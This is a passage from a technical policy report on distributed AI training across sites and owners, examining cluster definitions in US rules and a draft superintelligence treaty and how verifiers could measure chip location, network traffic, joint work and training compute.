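The smallest site in the design draws 300 megawatts and holds about 110,000 chips, so each of the 23 sites would be larger than the whole base example. Spreading a run over sites this large hardly helps a company hide it. Epoch AI considers very small data centres of little use for such a run, "except perhaps for concealing them". It expects companies to spread out mainly when they need more than about 10 gigawatts, because single campuses are simpler to run.

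Some companies are already building networks for training across sites. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, has said that the company's network between AI data centres supports up to 400 terabits per second and allows large training runs across several regions. The trillion-parameter model in the base example would need an average of 1.6 terabits per second to exchange gradients at every 10-second step. One per cent of Microsoft's stated capacity would be enough if it were available between two sites.

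Google introduced a network called Virgo in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, it is meant to let Google treat a whole campus as one system. A campus is still one site, although Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect sites that are farther apart. These announcements concern capacity and do not show which models, if any, the companies have trained with it.

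The premise that a training run takes place at one site has been false for runs by one owner since at least 2023. The public evidence is uneven, because the developers of the largest runs disclosed few figures and the best measurements come from tests or small models. But Gemini shows that a leading developer could train across sites, and NVIDIA's test suggests that doing so can take few extra chip-hours. Nobody has publicly demonstrated DiLoCo at that scale, but an owner with enough fibre can train across sites without it.

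### Several owners

Owners who connect over the internet can't buy more bandwidth so easily. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, assumes that a typical household can upload 60 Mbit/s. At that speed, training DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years if gradients were exchanged at every step. Multi-owner runs have therefore relied on low-communication methods from the start.

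Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 using DiLoCo with H = 100 and 8-bit values. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which works out to 6 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. The run peaked at 14 nodes of eight H100s each, or 112 chips. They typically trained for 38 minutes and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so they were computing about 82% of the time.

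INTELLECT-1 was a weak model. It scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%. LLaMA-2-7B, which Meta trained conventionally with about 40% more compute, scored 41.7%. But the training method may not be the main reason for INTELLECT-1's weakness, since Epoch AI judges it about as capable as a small Qwen model released around the same time and trained with similar compute.

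More compute didn't guarantee a better model. The version of Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter Consilience from its first run was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, using about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing. It used a different optimiser, DeMo, which exchanges compressed updates after every step.

Both projects admitted only approved contributors. Covenant AI, which reported its results in *Covenant-72B* in March 2026, let anyone with the necessary hardware join. Each participant (a "peer") had to supply at least eight B200s, a newer chip with roughly 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100. The 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

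6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

In each round, a peer trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and uploaded its compressed update to commercial cloud storage. A validator program then tested samples of the updates to see whether they lowered the model's loss, and chose up to 20 to combine. To catch peers that copied others' work, it checked whether an update lowered the loss more on the text assigned to that peer than on other text. Peers earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain that also recorded who took part.

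On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates, but the validator used updates from only 16.9 of them. Covenant AI kept more peers active than it needed so that it could replace any that dropped out. As a result, about 31% of submitted updates didn't go into the model, but a count of chip-hours would still include the time spent computing them.

At least 70 peers contributed over the whole run. Covenant AI calls this a lower bound on the number of participants because a blockchain identity can pass from one person to another. The count could also be too high if one participant registered several identities. A verifier could use the public record to see which identities took part, but would still need to find out who owned the chips and where they were.

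The link speeds in the report are hard to reconcile with its exchange times. Covenant AI gives limits of 0.5 Gbit/s for downloads and 0.11 Gbit/s for uploads, and an average of 70 seconds per exchange. At 896 bits per block of 4,096 parameters, one update is about 2 GB. Uploading it at 0.11 Gbit/s would take 143 seconds, and downloading the updates of 19 other peers at 0.5 Gbit/s would take ten minutes. The measured time would roughly fit speeds eight times as high. Perhaps the limits were in megabytes rather than megabits, or applied to each of a peer's eight chips. In that case, a peer would have needed a download speed of about 4 Gbit/s, similar to the links in Google's run.

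Covenant AI also reports a "compute utilization" of 94.5%, but this is the share of time the chips spent computing. In 20 minutes, a peer processed 30 batches of 192 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, or about 11.8 million tokens. Its eight B200s therefore performed about 4.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, or 24% of their peak. Including the time for exchanges, they averaged about 22% of peak, which is the measure of utilisation used in compute accounting. A verifier who assumed 40%, as in the base example, would therefore expect little more than half the chip-hours that the successful peers used.

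The finished model did well for its compute. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre using about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6% against LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. Covenant AI acknowledges that the comparison isn't controlled. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Covenant AI had access to newer training data, which could have made up for losses from the training method. Still, the result is good evidence that a run with dozens of contributors can produce a working model.

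Scattered chips can also be used to train a model after pre-training. In its INTELLECT-2 run, Prime Intellect further trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from scored answers. Over 800 nodes contributed to the run, according to Epoch AI. The nodes could generate answers separately, and generating answers used four times as much compute as updating the model. Prime Intellect carried out its next, larger run, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

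### The claim to the largest run

Covenant AI describes its run as the largest of its kind in both compute and parameters, but a competitor, the blockchain company 0G Labs, disputes this. MPost's *0G Labs Reports 107B Decentralized AI Breakthrough* (2026) reports 0G Labs' claim that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model, DiLoCoX-107B, with China Mobile in July 2025, and calls the model the largest decentralised AI system documented to date. It has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but the underlying paper describes a much more modest experiment.

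In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 160 A800s, an older Nvidia chip, in 20 servers. They limited the connections to 1 Gbit/s in software "to emulate decentralized slow-network environments". They don't report that the servers were at different sites or belonged to different owners. They trained for 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a small research dataset of roughly 100 million words, and don't state the total number of tokens.

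The system's reported speed was 3,728 tokens per second. For a model of this size, that is about 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second, the output of six H100s at 40% utilisation. At that rate, training on the 1.1 trillion tokens used for Covenant-72B would have taken more than nine years. A 90-day run would have used about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 4% of Covenant-72B's training compute.

The article's claim that the method is 357 times more efficient than conventional training is also easy to misread. The figure compares speeds that Qi and colleagues measured on the same throttled network, where conventional training, with its uncompressed exchange at every step, processed 10.4 tokens per second. A normal data centre would not have had this bottleneck.

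The model's loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for conventional training after the same number of steps, so its perplexity was about 35% higher. The researchers call the drop in quality negligible. The experiment shows that software can coordinate the training of a 107-billion-parameter model over slow links, but not that anyone fully trained such a model across several sites. 0G Labs said in March 2026 that it had begun to retrain the model publicly and would release the result.

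### How far these runs are from the frontier

Developers disclosed very different amounts about their runs, and a blank cell in the table means that the figure is missing from the reports. The FLOP figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B were calculated with the rule of thumb from their published parameter and token counts.

| Run | Date | Parameters (billions) | Training FLOP | Sites | Owners | Link speed (Gbit/s) | Reported by |
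|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | 2023 | | | Several | 1 | | Google |
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 nodes | Several | | Epoch AI; *Covenant-72B* |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | | | Several | | | OpenAI |
| Nemotron-4 340B test | 2025 | 340 | | 2 | 1 | | NVIDIA |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 | 2.9 × 10^23 | | Several | | *Covenant-72B* |
| DiLoCoX-107B | 2025 | 107 | | | | 1 (emulated) | Qi and colleagues |
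| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 peers at once | At least 70 peers in total | 0.5 down, 0.11 up (as stated) | *Covenant-72B* |
| Google's 12B model | 2026 | 12 | | 4 | 1 | 2–5 | Douillard |

Epoch AI's figures imply that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of that, and INTELLECT-1 about 1/8,000 of it. The Covenant-72B comparison understates the gap between multi-owner runs and the frontier, because Covenant-72B came out eight months after Grok 4. If frontier compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run of March 2026 would have used roughly 3,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

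The compute used in multi-owner runs has been growing faster than the compute used in frontier runs. In December 2025 Epoch AI calculated that it had increased 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. If both trends continued, multi-owner runs would match frontier runs after about five and a half years, in mid-2031. Covenant-72B falls below this trend, since Epoch AI had already estimated that the largest earlier runs used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. One run isn't enough to show whether growth has slowed, especially since this one was already under way when Epoch AI made the estimate.

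Epoch AI also estimates that the network behind Covenant-72B runs at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. But 20 peers working at the speed calculated above would deliver only about 8.5 × 10^16 FLOP per second, and 160 B200s couldn't reach Epoch AI's figure even at full speed. The estimate is probably ten times too high, which would make the network about 3,500 times slower than the data centre.

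The world has enough chips for a much larger run, but the difficulty is persuading their owners to take part. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, of which the largest data centre held less than 2%. If 1% of the total joined a run for 90 days at the 22% utilisation of Covenant-72B, it would deliver about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than half the compute used to train Grok 4.

To estimate how many participants a shared training run might attract, Epoch AI looked at two older networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. At that speed, a 100-day run would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the base example but enough to pass the European notification threshold. Bitcoin's mining network uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would pay for a gigawatt of AI data centres, which could train a model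 with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Folding@home is an optimistic guide to what volunteers could train, because its volunteers could work on separate simulations without agreeing on a shared model every few minutes. Bitcoin miners invest because they expect to be paid. Covenant AI also offers rewards, but it is unclear whether such rewards can attract billions of dollars of AI chips. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is technically feasible at frontier scale but unlikely to reach that scale this decade.

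The premise fails for multi-owner runs at the scale of Covenant-72B, but frontier scale remains untested. A verifier concerned with models around 10^23 FLOP already has to consider such networks, though they give little cause for concern yet if only models above 10^26 FLOP matter.

A few large owners could change this much sooner than thousands of small ones. In NVIDIA's test, both data centres belonged to Oracle, but two companies that trust each other and have a fast link could exchange gradients just as well. They could split the base example between them without volunteers, although a verifier would then need a rule for who declares the run. None of the runs in the table is known to have combined large data centres with different owners, but the obstacles are mainly commercial and political.

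## When separate groups of chips count as one cluster

If two companies each own half the chips in the base example, a verifier needs a rule for which chips to count together. Laws and draft treaties usually provide one by defining a cluster, a group of chips that counts as a single unit. The definitions use one or more of three criteria: the chips are in the same place, are connected by a fast link, or work together on one task. All three criteria identify the same chips when a run takes place inside one building, but they can give different results when it spans several sites.

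### The legal definitions

The US government's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies to report any cluster whose machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were connected by a network of over 100 Gbit/s, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. These conditions were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. The order also described the machines as "transitively connected", which means that if machine A is linked to B and B is linked to C, all three belong to the cluster, even without a direct link from A to C.

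Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s, roughly three times as many as the base example needs. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would supply 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The base example's 32,500 chips would therefore have fallen well short of a reportable cluster, even if they were all in one hall.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that would have required quarterly reports. The law firm Akin Gump, in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), describes the reportable clusters as networked at 300 Gbit/s or faster and capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. The firm mentions no requirement that the machines share a data centre. If its summary is complete, the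 department had raised the minimum network speed and dropped the shared-location requirement, so two distant data centres with a fast enough link could have counted as one cluster.

The proposal seems to have gone no further. AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

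Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set the bar over 6,000 times lower. Theirs is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Its "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips or networked cluster with a total capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

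- They are physically co-located.
- The bandwidth between their servers adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

The executive order required a cluster to meet every condition in its definition, while the draft treaty counts chips together if they meet any one of its conditions. Three servers with eight H100s each are a covered cluster if they are in the same building, even if they aren't connected. The multi-owner runs so far would also have counted. Each peer in the Covenant-72B run had at least eight B200s, or about 18 H100-equivalents, and would have been a covered cluster by itself. INTELLECT-1's nodes had only eight H100s each, but they would have counted together because they trained one model.

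Scher and colleagues evidently mean to cover only sets of interconnected chips, since their notes describe the covered clusters that way. Read literally, though, their phrase "any set of AI chips" also includes 17 unrelated H100s on different continents, which would make the conditions for a networked cluster superfluous.

The 25 Gbit/s condition is a compromise. Scher and colleagues wanted a speed that ordinary internet connections don't reach, so that private individuals wouldn't break the rules by accident. They also wanted to make it hard to train across several groups of chips that are each below the limit. But Google trained its 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, so the bandwidth condition doesn't achieve the second aim, and the condition on joint work has to.

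### Four test cases

Suppose a company has two groups of 60,000 H100s each. Each group can perform about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, and together they reach 1.2 × 10^20. Under the executive order's capacity condition, the company would have had to report them only if the two groups counted as one cluster. The table shows how many clusters there are under each criterion applied alone.

| Case | Same place | Fast link | Joint work |
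|---|---|---|---|
| Two buildings on one campus | One, if "place" means the campus | One, if the link is fast enough | One while they share a task |
| Two campuses 1,000 km apart on fast fibre | Two | One | One while they share a task |
| Two sites that exchange updates once an hour | Two | Usually two | One |
| Two sites that could be linked but are not | Two | Two | Two |

Two buildings on one campus may or may not count as one cluster, because the executive order's phrase "a single datacenter" could mean a building or a campus. A verifier could settle this by setting a maximum distance, though any number would be somewhat arbitrary. Google's data centres in Iowa and Nebraska, for example, could count as one place or several depending on the distance chosen.

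A rule based on place can also group chips that are doing unrelated work. If one building at a site serves customers while the other trains a model, the rule counts one cluster, even though only half of the chips took part in the training run. For the two distant campuses, the opposite error matters more, because the rule splits chips that train the same model. Distance made almost no difference to the chip-hours in NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Ashburn, but the rule would always count two clusters.

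The fast-link criterion handles the distant campuses better if the rule specifies how to measure speed. With 10-second steps, NVIDIA's test would have needed about 544 Gbit/s between the sites, which is above both American thresholds. But if the 1,536 chips at each site were in servers of eight, that is only 2.8 Gbit/s per server, far below either threshold. A company could also argue that the executive order's term "data center networking" doesn't cover long-distance fibre.

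Scher and colleagues avoid the first problem by adding up the bandwidth between all the servers. But a large data centre can easily have more than 25 Gbit/s of ordinary internet capacity, so two unrelated data centres could count as connected just because both are online. This is acceptable in the draft treaty, since each data centre would be a covered cluster anyway. A verifier who used the same definition to decide whose chips trained a particular model would add together a large part of the world's chips.

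Sites that exchange updates once an hour fall below every one of these speeds. For the trillion-parameter model in the base example, one exchange at 2 bytes per value is 2,000 GB:

2,000 GB × 8 bits ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 4.4 Gbit/s

The two sites still train one model, and the run still needs chip-hours from both. Only the joint-work criterion counts them as one cluster. Lowering the speed threshold to 4 Gbit/s would also include them, but it would include many other sites that just have a decent internet connection.

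When two sites could be linked but are not, all three criteria give the same answer, but that answer could change if the company later connects them. A rule that counted sites together whenever their owner could connect them would avoid this problem, but it would apply to almost any two data centres because low-communication training needs so little bandwidth. For compute accounting, it is enough to keep both sites in the declared stock and record when they were linked. A verifier with good evidence that no link existed during a run has reason to leave the second site out of that run's total.

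Whether chips work together is therefore the right criterion for deciding which ones could have contributed to a particular model. It is a poor criterion for deciding which chips a company must register, because the same two sites can be one cluster in March and two in June. Location is a much better criterion for registration, because buildings do not move and an inspector can visit them before training starts.

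### Rules that count compute per model

Some laws avoid the problem by applying their threshold to the model instead of the cluster. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models above 10^26 operations and includes the developer's later fine-tuning in the total. Neither threshold depends on where the chips were, who owned them or how fast their links were. The proposed Commerce rule also had a model threshold of 10^26 operations. It would have required a report on a model slightly larger than the base example, even though the chips that trained it were far below the cluster threshold.

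These rules give a verifier the total compute to account for, but they don't identify the chips that supplied it. They also rely on the developer's own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all depend on self-reported compute and have no independent technical way to check whether the figures are accurate or whether developers have disclosed every relevant run. It lists training spread across reporting boundaries as one way a run could escape a threshold.

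The draft treaty uses both kinds of rule. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and its cluster rule determines which hardware needs monitoring. Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100-equivalents to fit the training limits. They calculate that 16 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An H100 performs 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed used in the base example. At the base example's speed and 40% utilisation, the times would be about 18 days and five years.

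A size threshold for single clusters works as long as each small group of chips trains alone. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that such thresholds do not by themselves limit the compute of a training run, and proposes adding a memory threshold to the computing-capacity threshold. Memory matters because every DiLoCo learner has to hold the whole model, however many others take part.

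The treaty's approval procedure is also written for a single site. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are "physically present at the training facility". Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, falls within this range, but its chips were spread over many participants. The draft doesn't specify whether such a run would need one pair of inspectors or a pair at every location.

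The treaty deals with scattered chips mainly by consolidating them. It bars governments from keeping AI chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and its technical body can order them to consolidate further. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of small groups of chips might have to move them to a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If governments did this, a verifier would have fewer sites to compare, but the remaining sites could still train a model together.

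### Checking where the chips are

Place is the easiest criterion to check, at least for large sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable today, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents to be hard to hide, and think intelligence services could probably locate those with around 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. By their estimates, the 16-chip limit would therefore be hard to enforce. They chose it partly because lower limits would be even less feasible, though they say it might have to drop to eight.

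Under the draft treaty, each government would submit a register of its covered clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and announce planned transfers at least 14 days ahead. An inspector could then compare the chips in a hall with the register's entries for that hall.

Between visits, chips might be able to prove their location. In the best-developed method, a trusted server at a known place (a landmark) sends a chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If a landmark near Ashburn receives the answer 1 millisecond after sending the challenge, the signal has made a round trip in that time, so the chip is at most 150 km away and can't be in Chicago.

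The method is imprecise because signals travel more slowly than light in a vacuum and pass through network equipment, so the calculated limit is usually much larger than the true distance. In NVIDIA's test, a round trip between the two data centres took 21 milliseconds. From that delay alone, a verifier could conclude only that they were within 3,150 km of each other, about three times the actual distance. The method therefore needs landmarks close to where companies claim to keep their chips. It also can't tell two buildings on a campus apart, because a signal crosses half a kilometre of fibre and returns in about 5 microseconds, and ordinary network delays vary by more than that.

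*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the software version of this method as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. It cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen landmarks would suffice and that setting up and running the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. H100s already contain a protected processing area that could produce the cryptographic answers. A hardware version with strong protection against tampering still needs research and development.

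Scher and colleagues are more cautious about relying on data from the chips themselves. Drawing on an earlier study by Aarne and colleagues, they expect on-chip mechanisms in general to need two to five more years of development before they could withstand a state that cheats covertly, plus time to build new chips or retrofit old ones. Until then, they want inspectors on site. A less secure version may already be useful for export controls, where the question is whether a chip has left a permitted country.

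Even perfect location data would not be enough to decide whether separate groups of chips count as one cluster. Two campuses 1,000 km apart have the same coordinates whether they are training a model together or have never exchanged data.

### Checking the links

A verifier can check for a fast link by looking for equipment or by measuring traffic. The register in the draft treaty would list each cluster's interconnects along with its chips, and inspectors could compare the list with the cables and switches in the building. An inspection shows how much data a link could carry, but the verifier needs measurements over time to find out how much it actually carries.

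A stricter approach is to cap the traffic, so that chips can serve customers but can't take part in a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to limit communication to less than 1 GB per second outside an approved group of chips. It rates such limits as speculative if built into the chip and near-term if applied to the network around it. It also notes a lack of quantitative work on how low the limit would have to be. 1 GB per second is 8 Gbit/s, more than Google needed for its run across four regions.

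In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a prototype and tested a much lower limit of 1 MB per second (0.008 Gbit/s). That is less than a three-thousandth of the bandwidth in the draft treaty's definition. The two projects are connected because Scher supervised this one.

The case for a cap rests on the difference between training and inference, which means running a finished model to answer queries. Copies of a model in training have to exchange gradients, while copies that answer queries don't need to communicate with each other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin illustrate the difference with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and a gradient of about 1.34 TB. A node that sends and receives this amount in every 10-second training step handles around 270 GB per second. For inference, they assume a node of 72 chips that each process 10,000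 tokens per second at 2 bytes per token. That comes to 1.4 MB per second, so training needs nearly 200,000 times as much bandwidth.

For the test they rented two nodes with two A100s each, an older Nvidia chip, and connected them by 100 Gbit/s Ethernet. A small program on each node recorded the traffic and sent the readings to a central database, which raised an alert when they crossed a threshold. The traffic between the nodes was as follows:

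| Workload | Traffic between nodes |
|---|---|
| Conventional training of two language models | 2–3 GB per second |
| Training with DiLoCo | Bursts of 0.15–0.20 GB per second |
| Generating images | Up to about 0.7 MB per second |
| Answering text queries | About 0.01 MB per second |

The DiLoCo run was meant to imitate a developer trying to stay below the limit. It trained Llama 3.1 8B, and the nodes exchanged updates only every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. But the bursts were still at least 150 times the limit and more than 200 times the peak for image generation, so they triggered the alert.

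Spreading the same traffic evenly over the run probably wouldn't have avoided the alert. At 2 GB per second, the conventional run needed about 83 minutes to transfer 10 TB. If the DiLoCo run took as long, its 100 GB of traffic would average 20 MB per second, which is 20 times the limit.

With an alert, the verifier only learns that something happened, whereas an enforced cap would prevent it. At 2 bytes per value, the updates for 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB. Sending them once at 1 MB per second would take almost four and a half hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that a developer could in principle train for longer, but expect reasonable limits to slow a run by a prohibitive factor, such as 100.

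A limit on how much data can pass between two sites may be most useful for defining a cluster when the sites could be linked but are not. An owner who wants a verifier to count them separately could accept such a limit. The verifier would then have evidence of separation without having to guess what the owner intends.

The limit of 1 MB per second fits the small test better than a real data centre. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 is 1.4 MB per second for a single inference node, so an honest operator of that node would exceed the limit. Image generation comes close to it. A node that generated images continuously at the measured peak would also transfer about 2.5 GB in an hour, and the prototype raised an alert when more than 2 GB crossed the link in that time. Loading a model onto the chips before inference breaks the limit too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest exceptions for rare bursts, or a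 server that the verifier trusts to check each model before passing it on. They also expect developers with unusual workloads to negotiate their own thresholds.

The researchers acknowledge that their prototype is far from a working inspection tool. The monitoring software ran on the developer's own machines, so the developer could falsify the measurements. It monitored only the main network connection and the connection between chips inside each node, and it took readings every 15 seconds. The models fitted on one or two chips, while production systems spread a model over dozens. The researchers tested only the basic version of DiLoCo and don't know whether a dangerous run could work with substantially less traffic.

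The assumption behind the cap is also weaker for some kinds of training. It holds best for pre-training, in which a developer adjusts all of a model's parameters. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, so its network traffic looks like inference. Methods that adjust only a small share of the parameters exchange less data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave both for later work. Leaving out reinforcement learning already matters for multi-owner runs, since Prime Intellect used that method to train INTELLECT-2.

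In the experiment, traffic clearly separated pre-training from inference, even when the training used DiLoCo, but the cluster was small and the measurements were honest. The experiment hasn't yet shown that a verifier could rely on the same signal in a data centre whose owner wants to deceive the verifier.

### Checking for joint work

High traffic between two sites suggests joint training but doesn't prove it, since companies also copy backups and datasets between their data centres. To confirm that the sites were training together, the verifier has to find out what the chips were computing.

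Software can already recognise training from its power use, network traffic and chip activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports 95% accuracy across ten types of model when the operator cooperates. Accuracy falls when training is spread across several cloud providers, and nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work. Even if it correctly detected training at two sites, it might not show whether they were training one model or two.

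The draft treaty lists a more direct method, in which operators declare what their chips have been doing and the verifier reruns some of the declared work to see whether the results match. This check should reveal joint training, because every DiLoCo round starts from the combined changes of all the learners. An inspector with one site's records can reproduce a round from its starting parameters and the site's own data, but needs the updates from elsewhere to reproduce the starting parameters of the next round. If the operator declares the site as a self-contained run, rerunning the first round won't produce the parameters recorded at the start of the second.

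A verifier could then ask for the missing updates and check them against the records of the site that supposedly produced them. This would confirm that the two sites worked together and show which rounds each took part in, so the verifier could count them as one cluster for the period when they trained together. No one has demonstrated this method on a large multi-site run, and it depends on operators keeping complete records.

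## How much compute a multi-site run uses and how much its weights reveal

Once a verifier knows which chips trained together, it has to compare their capacity with the model's training compute. In a multi-site run, "training compute" can mean three different amounts:

- Merged compute is the arithmetic that shaped the final weights (the trained parameters), or 6 × parameters × merged tokens. A token counts as merged if the changes it caused reached the shared model.
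- Performed compute is all the arithmetic the chips did for the run, including work lost to failures and updates that the software discarded.
- Equivalent compute is what a single-site run would have needed to train an equally good model.

The difference between performed and merged compute is lost work. The difference between merged and equivalent compute is the distribution loss.

Suppose the model in the base example has a merged compute of 10^26 FLOP, but 5% of the tokens the chips processed never contributed to the shared model. The performed compute is then 10^26 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the run needs about 34,200 chips for 90 days instead of 32,500.

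Losses in real runs can be much larger. In the Covenant-72B run, the validator left out about 31% of the submitted updates. If the published total of 1.1 trillion tokens covers only the updates it used, the peers performed about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP, 44% more than the 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP that went into the merged updates.

A law with a compute threshold should therefore specify whether the threshold applies to merged or performed compute. A model with a merged compute of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP is below a threshold of 10^25, but if one token in twenty was lost, its performed compute is just above the threshold.

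A token can also be partly merged. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a learner sends a fragment of the model, trains for up to two more steps, and then overwrites the fragment with the shared version. This happens to each fragment every 24 steps, so the learner loses up to 8% of its changes to the fragment. A learner that misses the deadline for a fragment loses all its changes to that fragment since the last exchange. The simplest rule is to count a token as merged if any of its changes survived, because the chips did all the arithmetic for it either way.

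### How large the distribution loss is

Ordinary data-parallel training produces the same model at one site or at several, so it has no distribution loss. NVIDIA's two-site test took about 4% more chip-hours than one site would have, but only because the chips ran slightly slower. DiLoCo changes the training itself, so a DiLoCo model can be worse than an ordinary one trained on the same number of tokens.

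The most systematic measurements come from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of nine sizes, from 35 million to 10 billion parameters, with ordinary training and with DiLoCo. The DiLoCo runs had one, two, four or eight learners, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. At each size, they used the same number of tokens for both methods, about 20 per parameter. For models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, they searched extensively for the best learning rates and batch sizes. They trained the two largest models with settings predicted from the smaller ones, and with at most four learners.

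Their results are differences in loss, which a verifier has to convert into compute. In ordinary training, the loss fell in proportion to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. Since the number of tokens grew in step with N, compute grew with N², and the loss fell in proportion to compute^−0.0477. With 2.4 billion parameters and eight learners, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.351, against 2.326 for ordinary training:

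(2.351 ÷ 2.326)^(1 ÷ 0.0477) ≈ 1.25

DiLoCo therefore used about 25% more compute than an ordinary run would have needed to reach a loss of 2.351. The table shows the same conversion for the other losses that Charles and colleagues published. Negative values mean that DiLoCo needed less compute.

| Parameters | 2 learners | 4 learners | 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | +10% | +35% | +90% |
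| 550 million | +3% | +17% | +42% |
| 1.3 billion | +3% | +11% | +32% |
| 2.4 billion | −3% | +6% | +25% |
| 4 billion | −4% | +6% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −4% | +6% | Not tested |

A change of 0.001 in the loss shifts these values by roughly one percentage point, so the smallest differences mean little. But the distribution loss clearly grows with the number of learners and shrinks as models get larger, up to 2.4 billion parameters.

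Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow. The larger models support this for two learners, but for four learners the improvement stops at 2.4 billion parameters. They report a 0.18% gap in loss at 4 billion, which would be a further improvement, but the losses in the same table differ by 0.27%. Their fitted curves also predict that four learners would overtake ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters, yet four learners were still behind at 10 billion. The predicted training settings may have suited DiLoCo less well at these sizes. For eight learners, the curves cross near 10 billion parameters, but nobody tested eight learners at that size.

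The estimate of extra compute also depends on the baseline. DiLoCo with a single learner saves no communication, but it beat ordinary training at every model size because the outer optimiser improves training even with one learner. A developer with one site could also use this method. Compared with this stronger baseline, two learners needed about 6% more compute at 2.4 billion parameters and no more at 10 billion.

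DiLoCo has a clearer advantage when batches are large. Large batches let more chips work at once, but ordinary training gets worse quickly as batches grow. In the experiments, ordinary training fell behind DiLoCo with two and four learners, and eventually behind DiLoCo with eight. A developer who wants to finish quickly on a very large number of chips could therefore have a negative distribution loss.

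Frontier developers may also exchange updates less often or train on more tokens. Charles and colleagues tested gaps of up to 300 steps between exchanges. Longer gaps raised the loss, but by less for larger models. With up to four learners, low-communication training compared with ordinary training essentially as before when both used 4 or 16 times as many tokens.

Results from very small models vary more. Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization*, trained a three-layer language model. When two nodes exchanged updates every 128 steps, DiLoCo's perplexity was 3.6% higher than that of ordinary training, but with four nodes it was 2.3% lower. With 512 steps between exchanges, it was 5 to 7% higher for both node counts.

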